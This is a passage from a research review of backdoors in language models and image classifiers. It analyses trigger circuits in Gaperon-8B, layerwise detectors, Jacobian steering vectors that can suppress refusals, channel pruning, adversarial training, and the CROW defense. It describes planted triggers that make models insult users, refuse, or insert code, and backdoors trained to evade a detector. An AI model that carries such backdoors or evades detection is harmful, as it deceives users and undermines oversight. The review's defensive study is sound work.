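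$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.9 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each matrix stretches one direction 19 times as much as the other, yet their average is the identity matrix, which is isometric. Ostrow and colleagues prove a larger version of this and show that in all four models, the singular values of the average Jacobian differ markedly from those of individual ones. This objection applies to the eigenvalues and the triangular experiment, but not to the condition numbers in the table above, which come from individual passages.

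Averaging Jacobians is especially unhelpful for finding backdoors. For any input direction, Ostrow and colleagues write the gain of the average Jacobian as the typical individual gain times two factors between 0 and 1. The first factor is high if the response stays the same over the following tokens, and the second is high if the response is the same in different texts. A backdoor responds differently depending on whether the trigger is present, so the second factor can be small even where individual gains are large.

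### The route of one trigger

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces a backdoor through Gaperon-8B, a 32-layer language model whose developers planted a harmless trigger during pretraining. The trigger is three Latin words, nine tokens long, and it makes the model continue an English text in French 98.9 percent of the time. Reordering the words barely changes this rate, except that reversing them completely lowers it to 69.8 percent. Shuffling the nine tokens across word boundaries nearly always disables the trigger.

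The method, activation patching, takes three runs. The researchers run the model on a triggered text and save its internal states. They run it again with noise in place of the trigger's embeddings, which returns the output to English. Then they repeat the noisy run but restore one saved state, and record how much of the preference for French returns. They measure that preference as the average logit of a set of French tokens minus the average logit of a set of English ones.

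They found three stages:

- **Layers 3–7.** Attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, gather the trigger into the hidden state of the last token. The work is spread out: no head accounts for more than about 3 percent of the effect, and the top ten together account for 20 to 25 percent.
- **Layers 8–30.** The signal stays at that one position. Damaging the last token's hidden state at any layer removes the French output. Yet in much of this stretch, simple classifiers that recognize ordinary French text from hidden states label the triggered text as English.
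- **Layer 31.** The feed-forward part of the final layer turns the signal into French logits and accounts for about 62 percent of the effect.

Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal in the middle layers as orthogonal to the model's ordinary language direction, but their evidence is indirect. To find the ordinary direction, they subtracted the hidden states of 30 English sentences from those of their French translations. In layers 16 to 29, these differences did not share a common direction, so the team could not establish that the signal is orthogonal to it. They did establish that the signal has a causal effect where detectors trained on normal French miss it.

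The route also shares some parts with normal processing. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) compares the heads most important to the triggers with the heads that normally encode the output language, in Gaperon models with 1 to 24 billion parameters. The number of heads on both lists, divided by the number on either, was between 0.18 and 0.43. For two lists of ten heads, that would mean three to six in common. Kulumba and colleagues likewise found that the final layer treats the trigger's signal and a natural French signal alike, and that damaging the last position to stop the trigger can make the output incoherent. A constraint that weakened these shared parts would presumably weaken ordinary French as well.

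### Direction is not gain

None of these measurements determines how much the model amplifies the trigger. Patching measures the share of the final effect that restoring a state brings back. The signal could have length 1 from layer 8 to the output in one model, and length 0.01 in another until the last layer multiplies it by 100. Restoring the full hidden state at layer 15 would bring back all the French in both models.

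The model's sensitivity to its input depends on the length of the token embeddings as well as the change in output. The median French preference was 5.5 logits with the trigger and −0.5 with its tokens shuffled, a difference of 6. If the nine embeddings were orthogonal and had length 1, moving every token to a new place would change the input by about 4.2, so the preference would change by 1.4 logits per unit of input. If the embeddings had length 0.1, it would change by 14 logits per unit.

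One finding counts slightly against steady amplification through the middle of the network. Kulumba and colleagues restored the feed-forward outputs of layers 5 to 30 one at a time, and none brought French back, though one might expect them to if each had been strengthening the signal. But the effects were negative, between −5 and −20 percent, which is a known side effect of restoring one part of an otherwise damaged run, so the result is hard to interpret.

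A direct test would follow a matched pair of inputs, one with the trigger and one without, and calculate for each layer $l$ after the signal has reached the last token at layer $m$

$$g_l = \frac{\|\tilde h^{(l)} - h^{(l)}\|}{\|\tilde h^{(m)} - h^{(m)}\|},$$

where $\tilde h$ and $h$ are the last token's hidden states with and without the trigger. The number would mean little on its own, since hidden states often grow with depth anyway. It would need comparison with the same ratio for a shuffled trigger, and for useful changes such as the one word that turns an acceptable request into one the model should refuse. If the backdoor's ratio were much the highest, a limit on gain would have something to select on.

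### Unusual steps between layers

Three of the four developers of CROW have since built a detector that looks at changes between layers. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, leave the model's weights alone and check each prompt before the model writes its first word. For the last token of the prompt they compute the step from each layer to the next,

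$$\delta_l = h^{(l+1)} - h^{(l)}.$$

They then compare the step at each layer, $\delta_l$, with the steps for 200 clean prompts. They subtract the clean average from each coordinate and divide by the clean standard deviation, and the length of the resulting vector is the layer's score. A formula combines the scores of all layers, allowing for correlations between them. If the combined score exceeds a threshold, the system returns a standard message instead of an answer.

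They tested 56 backdoored models, which covered four base models, seven kinds of trigger and two planted behaviors, negative sentiment and unwarranted refusal. Nearly all the attacks worked almost every time without a defense. With the detector, the averages were as follows:

| Model | Attack success rate, % | Same, including excluded cases, % | Clean prompts blocked, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 15.2 |
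| Gemma-2-9B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 14.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.2 | 9.4 | 12.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.3 | 6.8 | 15.7 |

The excluded cases are one backdoored Llama model and one backdoored Qwen model that also showed the planted behavior on clean prompts. The detector missed about 77 percent of triggered prompts in both models.

These are strong detection results, but the detector has a high false-positive rate, blocking roughly one clean prompt in seven. If one prompt in 10,000 contained a trigger, the detector would block about 1,500 clean prompts for every triggered one. Min and colleagues had aimed for a false-positive rate of 10 percent and attribute the excess to the small number of calibration prompts.

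They describe triggered inputs as causing abnormal jumps between layers, but the score measures how unusual a step is, not how large. Suppose the change in one coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.01 and the change in another has a standard deviation of 1. An extra change of 0.1 in the first is ten standard deviations, while an extra change of 2 in the second, though 20 times as large, is only two. A step can also score highly for being too small. If a layer normally moves a coordinate by $5 \pm 0.5$ but doesn't move it at all on some input, that is ten standard deviations.

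Min and colleagues report that the deviations that distinguish triggered prompts from clean ones are concentrated in the coordinates that vary least on clean text. On Llama-3, their score separated the two kinds of prompt better than any of 15 other signals, including the lengths of hidden states and the cosine similarity that CROW uses. If triggers mainly produced large steps, simpler measures of size should have done about as well.

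Ostrow and colleagues prove that a strongly amplified direction can carry almost all or almost none of the variation in the hidden states, so low variance does not imply high gain. In the four models they measured, the directions with the most variation had surprisingly high gain compared with random directions. An unusual change along a low-variance direction may therefore receive little amplification afterwards, while a change along a high-gain direction may look entirely normal.

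An attacker can also train a backdoor to look normal. Min and colleagues planted three kinds of trigger in Llama-3 while penalizing the detector's score on triggered examples. With a light penalty, the detector still caught everything. With the heaviest penalty, the attack success rate was 4 percent for one trigger, 16.5 percent for another and 76.5 percent for the third, an instruction at the start of the prompt. So at least some backdoors do not need an unusual path through the layers. This is close to the test needed for the training-based explanation of CROW, though the attacker was evading a different measure.

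Useful but uncommon inputs look unusual to the detector too. Min and colleagues ran it on clean models with plainly worded harmful requests that contained no trigger or trick. It flagged 27 percent of them on Llama-3, 61 percent on Gemma-2, 65 percent on Qwen2.5-7B and 92 percent on Qwen2.5-14B. Blocking these requests does no harm, since the model should refuse them anyway. But a training method that smoothed away everything unusual would affect the inputs on which a model has to behave differently from normal. Subject matter can also make a prompt look unusual. A detector calibrated on general instructions did not transfer to questions about email or code.

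### What strongly amplified directions encode

In *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, Ayyub and Strand computed the Jacobian from one layer of Qwen3-14B to a later one and found its leading right singular vectors, the input directions that the matrix stretches most. They then added these vectors to the hidden states and observed how the model's behavior changed.

On seven sets of questions about risky AI behavior, the vectors changed the model's answers more than vectors derived from contrasting examples, a standard method, and they transferred better between sets. Because each pair of layers takes only about 15 forward passes, Ayyub and Strand could map every pair in the model. From a single request for a phishing email, they found vectors that stopped the model from refusing, and these also worked on some other categories of harmful request. Useful vectors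 were easiest to find on prompts where the model faces a decision, though some vectors brought out otherwise latent behaviors.

High gain therefore seems to mark directions in which a small push changes a decision, including whether to refuse. A constraint that reduced the gain in those directions might make it harder to push the model out of refusing, but it might equally make it harder for one dangerous word in a request to trigger a refusal. The experiment can't distinguish these effects, because adding a vector from outside shows what a direction can do but not whether the model normally uses it.

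Trained models also tend to amplify widely shared parts of the hidden state more. Fernando and Guitchounts grouped coordinates whose values rise and fall together, then compared coordinates linked to several groups with coordinates linked to only one. In trained OLMo, 24 of 32 layers amplified the well-connected coordinates significantly more, while no layers did before training. Llama showed the same pattern in 16 of 32 layers. The effects are moderate, and they are reversed in 13 of Gemma's 42 layers. The pattern appears on ordinary text, which would be unexpected if amplification were mainly a feature of rare, isolated behaviors.

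## Backdoor experiments in image classifiers

In 2022, researchers tested what happens to a backdoor in an image classifier when the parts of the network that amplify most are removed, which the measurements in language models don't show. The results are the most direct support for the idea that backdoors depend on unusually high gain. Results from training whole networks to be less sensitive are much less encouraging.

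### Pruning the most sensitive channels

A layer of a convolutional network consists of channels, each of which slides a small filter over the image and records how strongly each spot matches it. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, reasoned that a channel that detects a trigger must respond strongly to a small change in the image, so it should have a high Lipschitz constant. Instead of the exact constant they use an upper bound. For channel $k$ of layer $l$, it is

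$$\mathrm{Lip}\big(F_k^{(l)}\big) \;\le\; \|w_k^{(l)}\| \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} \sigma\big(W^{(i)}\big),$$

where $F_k^{(l)}$ is the function from the image to the channel's output, $w_k^{(l)}$ holds the channel's own weights, and $\sigma(W^{(i)})$ is the spectral norm of layer $i$. The product is the same for every channel in a layer, so comparing channels within a layer takes only the first factor. If batch normalization follows the filter, Zheng and colleagues first merge its scaling into the weights.

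Their method, Channel Lipschitzness-based Pruning (CLP), calculates the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ of these values in each layer and sets every channel whose value exceeds $\mu + u\,s$ to zero. Suppose 63 channels in a layer have a value of 1 and one has a value of 3. The mean is 1.03 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so with $u = 3$ the threshold is 1.78 and CLP zeroes only the channel with a value of 3. The method needs no images and took under three seconds on an ordinary processor.

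Zheng and colleagues tested it on ResNet-18, a standard network with residual connections, against seven attacks on CIFAR-10 and seven on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. By default, 10 percent of the training images were poisoned. They set $u$ to 3 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for Tiny ImageNet, and gave the rival methods 500 or 1,000 clean images. The averages over the seven attacks were:

| Defense | CIFAR-10 accuracy, % | CIFAR-10 ASR, % | Tiny ImageNet accuracy, % | Tiny ImageNet ASR, % |
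|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.03 | 98.72 | 63.43 | 97.47 |
| Fine-tuning on clean images | 92.47 | 36.07 | 58.91 | 55.93 |
| CLP | 93.36 | 2.81 | 62.39 | 1.89 |

A clean classifier that is 93 percent accurate on every class, with errors spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, would mistakenly pick the attacker's class for about 0.8 percent of images from other classes. CLP brought most of the CIFAR-10 models close to that rate. It did worst against an attack that generates a different trigger for each image, which still succeeded 9.9 percent of the time on CIFAR-10 and 8.7 percent on Tiny ImageNet. Fine-tuning was erratic, cutting one patch attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 to 2 percent but leaving another's at 99.99 percent.

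### Why trigger channels stand out

Zheng and colleagues also measured what they call trigger-activated change, the average difference in a channel's output between the same test images with and without the trigger. In a ResNet-18 with a patch trigger, this change correlated strongly with the bound, and most channels with extreme changes had abnormally high bounds.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because doubling a channel's weights doubles both its bound and its response to any change in the image, whether or not that change is a trigger. The pruning results are more convincing. As Zheng and colleagues lowered $u$, the attack success rate fell to nearly zero well before accuracy began to drop, so the channels with the highest bounds mattered far more to the backdoor than to accuracy on ordinary images.

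The separation was narrowest for a clean-label attack, in which the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, without changing their labels. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this attack produces less extreme channels. The best threshold $u$ also depends on the architecture. It was about 9 for VGG-16, an older design without residual connections. That value fails on the other networks, although values of 3 to 4 worked reasonably well on all of them. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the attack success rate, so they have to choose $u$ without seeing whether it worked.

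Batch normalization may account for part of the separation. It divides each channel's output by that channel's standard deviation over the training data. If a channel gives 1 on triggered images and 0 on all others, and a share $p$ of the images contains the trigger, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Normalization then multiplies the channel's gain by 3.3 when $p$ is 10 percent, by 10 when it is 1 percent and by 32 when it is 0.1 percent. A channel that responds only to a rare feature would therefore get a high bound because the feature is rare, even if the feature is useful.

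Average accuracy does not show whether CLP also deletes such channels. The loss of 0.67 percentage points on CIFAR-10 equals 67 of the 10,000 test images, which could include every example of some uncommon kind of image. Zheng and colleagues did not compare the backdoor with useful behaviors of similar rarity, so their experiment is evidence only that CLP affects the backdoor more than it affects the classification of ordinary images.

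CLP also does not make a network near-isometric. Its threshold is relative, so if every channel in a layer had ten times the gain, the threshold would be ten times as high and CLP would delete the same channels. The remaining channels keep their original gain. Deleting a channel also removes any difference between inputs that only that channel detected, which moves the layer further from satisfying the lower half of a two-sided bound. The experiment supports the premise that ordinary poisoning produces unusually sensitive trigger detectors, at least in these networks, but it does not test a constraint on signal propagation.

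### Later tests of channel pruning

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, tested 16 defenses against 12 attacks on four image datasets and four architectures, with 0.1 to 10 percent of the training images poisoned. On CIFAR-10 with a variant of ResNet-18, the attack success rate after CLP rose with the share of poisoned images in most cases. They suggest that the backdoor uses more channels when more images are poisoned, which makes it harder to prune all those channels without hurting accuracy. The rise is also consistent with the arithmetic of batch normalization, which amplifies a more common trigger less. Part of the rise may reflect stronger attacks, because their success rate without any defense rose too.

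Zheng and colleagues found that the poisoning rate made little difference, except that the clean-label attack survived best at the lowest rate, 1 percent, where it still succeeded on about 10 percent of triggered images. They also described the method as robust to the choice of the threshold $u$, but Wu and colleagues found that the threshold very strongly affected both accuracy and attack success.

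A side result from Wu and colleagues bears on signal propagation. For each neuron, they picked the images that activated it most, from a set that was half clean and half poisoned, and recorded the share that were poisoned. The highest share in each layer was sometimes very low in VGG-19, which has no residual connections, and steadier in two networks that have them. They tentatively infer that residual connections may amplify a backdoor's signal as it passes through the network. But the share measures how exclusively a neuron responds to poisoned images, not how much the signal is amplified, and the three architectures differ in many other ways.

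In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Koffas and colleagues (2025) tested 12 attacks against 17 defenses. Defenses that act on a model's weights, such as CLP, easily mitigated attacks designed to be inconspicuous in the images or in the hidden states. But backdoors trained to evade this kind of defense can survive it.

### Sensitivity to weights is a different quantity

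Several of the competing defenses also target "sensitivity" or "sharpness", but in their case the terms refer to how quickly the loss rises when the weights move slightly away from their trained values. Researchers usually measure this by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights.

Sharpness can change while a network's function stays the same. Consider a two-layer network $f(x) = w_2 w_1 x$ that should reproduce its input, with a loss of half the squared error. It does so perfectly, with a gain of 1, both when $w_1 = w_2 = 1$ and when $w_1 = 100$ and $w_2 = 0.01$. At $x = 1$, the largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian is 2 for the first pair of weights and about 10,000 for the second.

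A classifier with high gain can also sit in a very flat part of the loss landscape. For example, a classifier with the score $20x$ has a gain of 20. If its training inputs are all 1 or −1 and it labels them correctly, the logistic loss has a curvature of only about $2 \times 10^{-9}$, because the classifier is already so confident that small changes to the weight hardly change the loss.

Adversarial Neuron Pruning, a competing method to CLP, perturbs the weights of a backdoored model and deletes the neurons whose perturbation affects the output most. Zheng and colleagues point out that it measures how the output responds to a channel, whereas CLP measures how the channel responds to the image. In their tests, it left average attack success rates of about 18 percent on both datasets. The CIFAR-10 comparison is questionable because the published results for this method and another competing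 method are identical to two decimals against three of the seven attacks, which looks like a copying error. Another defense, FT-SAM, fine-tunes the model with sharpness-aware minimization, which searches for weights around which the loss stays low.

Wu and colleagues measured the Hessian of backdoored CIFAR-10 models. On clean images, the loss landscape was relatively flat for most of the models. On triggered images, it was even flatter for some attacks and very sharp for others, including the simple patch attack, so neither flatness nor sharpness identifies a backdoor. Four different defenses generally made the landscape sharper, two of them most of all. Removing a backdoor is evidently different from flattening the loss, and success at either is poor evidence about the effect of limiting the Jacobian with respect to inputs.

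### Training on small perturbations can strengthen a backdoor

CLP works on a trained network. A constraint during training could do more, because the network is still learning from the poisoned examples and can respond to the constraint by learning something else. Adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images, is the best-studied way to reduce sensitivity near the training data. *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (Weng, Lee and Wu, 2020) found that adversarial training made backdoors more effective.

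The experiments used a clean-label attack with a small patch in the corner of the image and a poisoning rate of 5 percent. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, adversarial training could change each color value by up to 8 of its 255 levels. The experiments also tested a Lipschitz penalty, proposed in 2017, on the gradients of the class scores at the training images. "Attacked accuracy" below means accuracy on adversarially altered images without the trigger.

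| Data and training | Clean accuracy, % | Attacked accuracy, % | Backdoor success, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits), ordinary | 99.1 | 0 | 17.2 |
| MNIST, adversarial | 98.8 | 93.4 | 67.2 |
| MNIST, Lipschitz penalty | 99.3 | 0 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 90.0 | 0 | 64.1 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 79.3 | 48.9 | 99.9 |
| CIFAR-10, Lipschitz penalty | 88.2 | 0 | 75.6 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 72.4 | 0.1 | 3.9 |
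| ImageNet, adversarial | 55.5 | 18.4 | 65.4 |

The effect of adversarial training is large and holds across several settings. Weng and colleagues found it again with networks twice as wide, with a limit on the Euclidean length of the perturbation, and with fast one-step attacks. Adversarial training raised the success rate of even a single-pixel trigger from 31 to 70 percent on CIFAR-10.

Adversarial training gives no protection here because a patch that turns black pixels white changes each color value by 255 levels, about 32 times the change that the training teaches the network to ignore. Weng and colleagues attribute the stronger backdoor to a shift from faint, brittle cues to bold ones during adversarial training, since a patch is a bold cue that always accompanies the same class. In a clean-label attack, an ordinary network can classify the poisoned images from their normal content,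 so learning the patch helps it little. It helps more when the network can no longer use faint cues. The meta-reviewer for NeurIPS (2020), which published the paper, favored this narrower reading, in which robust networks pick up triggers that are consistent with the class. This explanation can't be complete, because removing the blue color from a small region also made a more effective trigger after adversarial training, though that change is hardly a bold cue to the human eye.

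The Lipschitz penalty is closer to the proposal, but it gave opposite results on the two datasets. These results are also hard to interpret because the penalized networks classified none of the attacked images correctly, which shows that the penalty did not make them insensitive to input changes.

Weng and colleagues got a clearer result from interval bound propagation. This method calculates the range of each unit's possible values when all pixels vary within a set limit, and trains the network so that the label provably stays the same. On MNIST, the label was provably stable for 84 percent of test images, and backdoor success rose from 36 to 92 percent. On CIFAR-10 with a poisoning rate of 0.5 percent, backdoor success rose from 82 to 100 percent, while accuracy fell from 89 to 51 percent. A network can therefore have a verified limit on its sensitivity around ordinary images and still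 contain a backdoor that works every time.

Adversarial training had one apparent advantage for defenders, which was that a backdoor was easier to remove afterward. Neural Cleanse reconstructs a likely trigger from the finished network and then trains the network to ignore it. After this repair, a complicated watermark trigger still worked on 39 percent of CIFAR-10 images in a model trained the ordinary way, but on only 1 percent in an adversarially trained model. The attacker had changed the labels for only one of the two models, so adversarial training may not explain the whole difference.

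Several later studies looked at the same trade-off. According to *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), they generally observed that robustness to certain adversarial attacks, though not necessarily all, may make a model more vulnerable to backdoors.

### The perturbation has to resemble the trigger

In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Backdoor Attacks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2023) called Weng and colleagues' findings incomplete because Weng's group had ignored how the effect changes with perturbation size. They also noted that the earlier study had mainly tested one kind of perturbation against one kind of trigger. They put a patch on 0.5 percent of the CIFAR-10 training images and confirmed that ordinary adversarial training fails for perturbations of up to 12 levels. The backdoor worked every time, and clean accuracy fell to about 80 percent. At 16 levels the backdoor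 disappeared, but clean accuracy fell to about 70 percent.

Gao and colleagues then replaced the changes in color with small shifts in pixel positions. This spatial adversarial training reduced the attack success rate to about 3 percent, with a clean accuracy of about 84 percent. They think it works because moving the pixels breaks up the patch.

The results reversed when the trigger was a faint picture of Hello Kitty blended across the whole image. Adversarial training with changes of up to 4 levels lowered the backdoor's success rate from 98.5 to 4.6 percent, with accuracy at 87.2 percent. Spatial training failed to remove this backdoor even with four times the budget that had removed the patch backdoor.

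Random perturbations suppressed the backdoors less well than adversarial ones. In the 2022 preprint of the study, the patch still worked on 45 percent of images after training with random spatial changes that reduced accuracy about as much as the adversarial ones. With random noise, the blended trigger still worked on 57 percent. The benefit therefore comes from training against the worst perturbations of the right kind.

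Gao and colleagues refute the idea that adversarial training always strengthens backdoors. Their results give weaker support to the idea that low sensitivity removes them, because a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't choose the perturbation to match. To address this, they combined color and spatial changes in one training procedure. On CIFAR-10 this reduced the average success rate over seven attacks from 97.2 to 2.4 percent, but accuracy fell from 94.4 to 81.6 percent. On CIFAR-100 accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points, from about 76 percent, and one blended trigger still worked on 23 percent of images. Pruning a few channels had achieved a similar reduction in attack success on CIFAR-10 while lowering accuracy by less than one point, though with different poisoning rates.

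Bounding the Lipschitz constant would not require guessing what the trigger looks like, because the bound limits how strongly the network can respond to any input change of a given length, including useful ones.

### How close anyone has come to the direct test

Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared other constraints on hidden states in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on photographs of five kinds of flowers, replacing 10 percent of the target class with images of other flowers that carried a black square. They trained 50 networks for each of four regularizers, which are extra terms or procedures that restrict what a network learns.

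Without a regularizer, the backdoor worked on 82 percent of triggered images on average. The soft-nearest-neighbor loss, which depends on the distances between images of the same class and of different classes in the last hidden layer, reduced this to 51 percent, though the result varied considerably between runs. Two other regularizers helped less: contrastive loss, which pulls hidden states of the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart, and logit squeezing, which penalizes the length of the vector of class scores. Manifold Mixup, which trains on blends of hidden states, did not help. Accuracy on clean images fell only slightly under the first three.

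None of the four constrains singular values or the Jacobian, and contrastive loss works directly against isometry because it shrinks some distances and enlarges others. Logit squeezing comes closest to addressing the output scale, which the earlier argument identified as important and CROW's consistency loss does not limit. However, it limits that scale only on the training images.

Plain retraining did far better than any of the regularizers. In a related experiment with the same architecture and trigger, Truong and colleagues continued training on clean photographs, and the attack's success rate fell from 75 to 8 percent with no loss of accuracy. They set aside 19 percent of their data for the clean set, while Zheng and colleagues allowed the fine-tuning methods only 1 percent, which may be why fine-tuning performed so much worse in the CLP experiments. A constraint on signal propagation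 would have to beat plain retraining.

None of these studies trained Parseval or spectrally normalized networks on poisoned data. Weng and colleagues' Lipschitz penalty and interval bounds are the nearest equivalents, and both restrict the network only around the training images. A bound that holds for every input might have a different effect, but simple arithmetic suggests that even a strict one would still allow the usual triggers. In a 1-Lipschitz classifier, turning a 3×3-pixel patch from black to white could overturn a lead of up to $5.2\sqrt{2} \approx 7.3$, about 20 times the lead of 0.35 in the earlier example of a certified decision. Blending in another picture at 10 percent opacity moves the image by about 1.7 if the two pictures typically differ by 0.3 in each color value, on a scale from 0 to 1. That is enough to overturn a lead of more than 2. The bound therefore permits both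 backdoors, but only an experiment on poisoned data can show whether a network trained under it would learn them.

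## Backdoor experiments in language models

The main evidence from language models comes from a backdoor defense called CROW. The mathematical argument for CROW doesn't hold, but it could still work for another reason. Min and colleagues tested it on 32 backdoored models and report that it works. Other researchers have since tested it against their own attacks.

### From a measurement to a training objective

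CROW began with a comparison of clean and backdoored versions of Llama-2-7B. Min and colleagues ran ordinary and triggered prompts through both and calculated the cosine similarity between hidden states in consecutive layers. The trigger barely changed these similarities in the clean model but disrupted them in the backdoored one, mainly in the early and middle layers. The researchers suggest that the backdoored model overfits to the few poisoned examples, which produces abrupt changes in the direction of its hidden states that ordinary text doesn't cause.

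Comparison with the clean model rules out the possibility that the trigger words are odd enough to disrupt any model, but it doesn't establish that the backdoor needs the disruption to work.

The defense turns the measurement into a training objective. For each batch of clean text, it shifts the embeddings in the direction that increases the consistency loss, computes that loss on the shifted text as an average over tokens and layers, $L_{\text{cons}}^{\text{adv}}$, and updates the weights to reduce

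$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{LM}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{cons}}^{\text{adv}} ,$$

where $L_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token of the unshifted text.

The weight $\alpha$ was 5.5 for most backdoors and 11 for those that make a model refuse requests. Both values make the penalty strong. If every hidden state turns by 20 degrees per layer, the consistency loss is 0.06, which adds 0.33 to the objective when $\alpha = 5.5$. Lowering the probability of every correct token by 28 percent would add the same amount. When $\alpha = 11$, the equivalent reduction is 48 percent.

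The training took less than four minutes on one GPU. Min and colleagues made five passes over 100 clean samples from Alpaca, the instruction dataset that they had also poisoned. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small correction to them. They had also used LoRA to plant the backdoors.

The triggers were the word "BadMagic" and the phrases "Discussing OpenAI" and "Current year: 2024". Three attacks used one trigger each, a fourth put one of the three at random into each poisoned example, and a fifth put in all three. Depending on the model, the trigger caused an insult ("You are stupid!"), a refusal, or an extra line in a program.

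### How much CROW removed

The table gives average attack success rates and MT-Bench scores. MT-Bench is a set of open-ended questions, and GPT-4o-mini graded the models' first answers from 0 to 10. The fine-tuning control used the same 100 clean samples without the consistency loss.

| Model and planted behavior | ASR, no defense, % | ASR, fine-tuning, % | ASR, CROW, % | MT-Bench, no defense | MT-Bench, fine-tuning | MT-Bench, CROW |
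|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, insults | 33.2 | 10.2 | 0.5 | 2.51 | 5.27 | 3.77 |
| Llama-2-7B, refusals | 84.1 | 66.4 | 4.7 | 4.39 | 4.61 | 4.19 |
| Llama-2-13B, insults | 57.2 | 30.3 | 2.1 | 2.65 | 5.48 | 4.59 |
| Llama-2-13B, refusals | 90.1 | 63.0 | 7.0 | 4.99 | 4.79 | 4.56 |
| Mistral-7B, insults | 53.3 | 42.5 | 1.8 | 3.41 | 5.30 | 3.93 |
| Mistral-7B, refusals | 85.3 | 78.4 | 1.7 | 5.18 | 5.11 | 4.54 |
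| CodeLlama-7B, extra code | 63.4 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 3.00 | 4.76 | 3.95 |
| CodeLlama-13B, extra code | 73.0 | 9.9 | 3.0 | 3.18 | 4.83 | 4.53 |

(For refusals on Llama-2-7B, the paper prints an undefended average of 92.1 percent, but the five individual rates average 84.1.)

CROW brought the attack success rate below 5 percent in 28 of the 32 models. The two largest exceptions were refusal backdoors. The one-word trigger still worked 19.6 percent of the time on Llama-2-7B, and the three-phrase trigger worked 25 percent of the time on Llama-2-13B.

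Some of the backdoors were weak initially. On Llama-2-7B, the year trigger produced an insult only 5 percent of the time, and two of the five attacks account for most of the 33 percent average. Plain fine-tuning removed the weakest backdoors completely but was inconsistent against strong ones. On Llama-2-13B, it cut the success rate of one refusal trigger from 91 to 1 percent but left the three-phrase trigger at 84 percent.

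CROW's advantage over fine-tuning is clearest for refusals, which are the cases with the doubled penalty. This is awkward for a defense that is supposed to need no knowledge of the attack. A defender who doesn't know what the backdoor does can't tell whether to set $\alpha$ to 5.5 or 11, and would have to use the higher value on every suspect model to be safe.

### What caused the removal

The argument for CROW concerns the gain of each layer, but Min and colleagues did not measure any Jacobians or singular values. They also did not track how the difference between triggered and clean hidden states changes from layer to layer, either before or after the repair. Their evidence about the cause comes from variants of the training, which the table compares on Llama-2-7B for the one-word and three-phrase triggers. The last column averages the MT-Bench scores of the four models in each row.

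| Training | Insults, one word, ASR % | Insults, three phrases, ASR % | Refusals, one word, ASR % | Refusals, three phrases, ASR % | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0 | 63.3 | 94.5 | 82.2 | 3.6 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 21.7 | 26.1 | 98.5 | 46.4 | 5.0 |
| Penalty on embeddings only | 2.6 | 9.3 | 98.0 | 30.2 | 4.3 |
| Consistency loss, embeddings not shifted | 1.6 | 3.2 | 49.0 | 18.8 | 4.3 |
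| CROW | 0.5 | 2.1 | 19.6 | 2.4 | 4.0 |

The third row complicates the apparent conclusion that the consistency loss causes most of the effect. That variant replaces the consistency loss with a penalty for differences between the original and shifted embeddings. As Min and colleagues describe it, the two sets of embeddings differ only by a shift of fixed size. Small changes to the layers' weights don't affect that difference, so the penalty doesn't train the layers. The run therefore amounts to fine-tuning on clean text with CROW's other settings.

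Yet it removed far more of the insult backdoors than the plain fine-tuning control did, and it lowered MT-Bench scores about as much as the consistency loss did. A likely explanation is that the control used a lower learning rate. CROW's learning rate was 0.001, five times the rate used to plant the backdoors. Min and colleagues say that the control used the same samples, but they don't say whether it used the same learning rate.

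If this reading is right, ordinary fine-tuning at CROW's settings accounts for nearly all the removal of insults. The consistency loss and the embedding shift still matter for refusals. The results include no measure of variation between runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

The measure of consistency seems not to matter much. On CodeLlama-7B, Min and colleagues replaced the cosine with KL divergence, which treats each hidden state as a probability distribution and measures how much two distributions differ. With suitable weights, this removed the backdoor about as well. Several ways of discouraging change between layers may therefore have the same effect.

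The penalty also affects behavior that nobody planted. Min and colleagues applied CROW to a clean Llama-2-7B, then attacked it by searching for strings of text that make a model comply with harmful requests. The attack's success rate was 63 percent without CROW, 60 percent with $\alpha = 1$, 42 percent with $\alpha = 5.5$ and 29 percent with $\alpha = 11$. The penalty apparently makes the model less responsive to some unusual inputs other than planted triggers. This helps against attacks, but the experiment did not test whether the model also became less responsive to unusual inputs that it should respond to.

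### What it cost

Min and colleagues conclude that CROW preserves helpfulness, because its MT-Bench scores are often close to or above those of the undefended models. But poisoning had already damaged some of those models. One backdoored Llama-2-7B scored 1.00 with no defense, 3.89 with CROW, and 5.15 after fine-tuning on 100 clean samples. The models' scores before poisoning would be a better baseline, but the paper doesn't give them.

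Compared with plain fine-tuning, CROW scored lower in all eight rows of the first table, by 0.2 to 1.5 points. Some of this gap may come from the harsher training settings and not from the penalty. A separate test on CodeLlama-7B varied only the penalty's weight:

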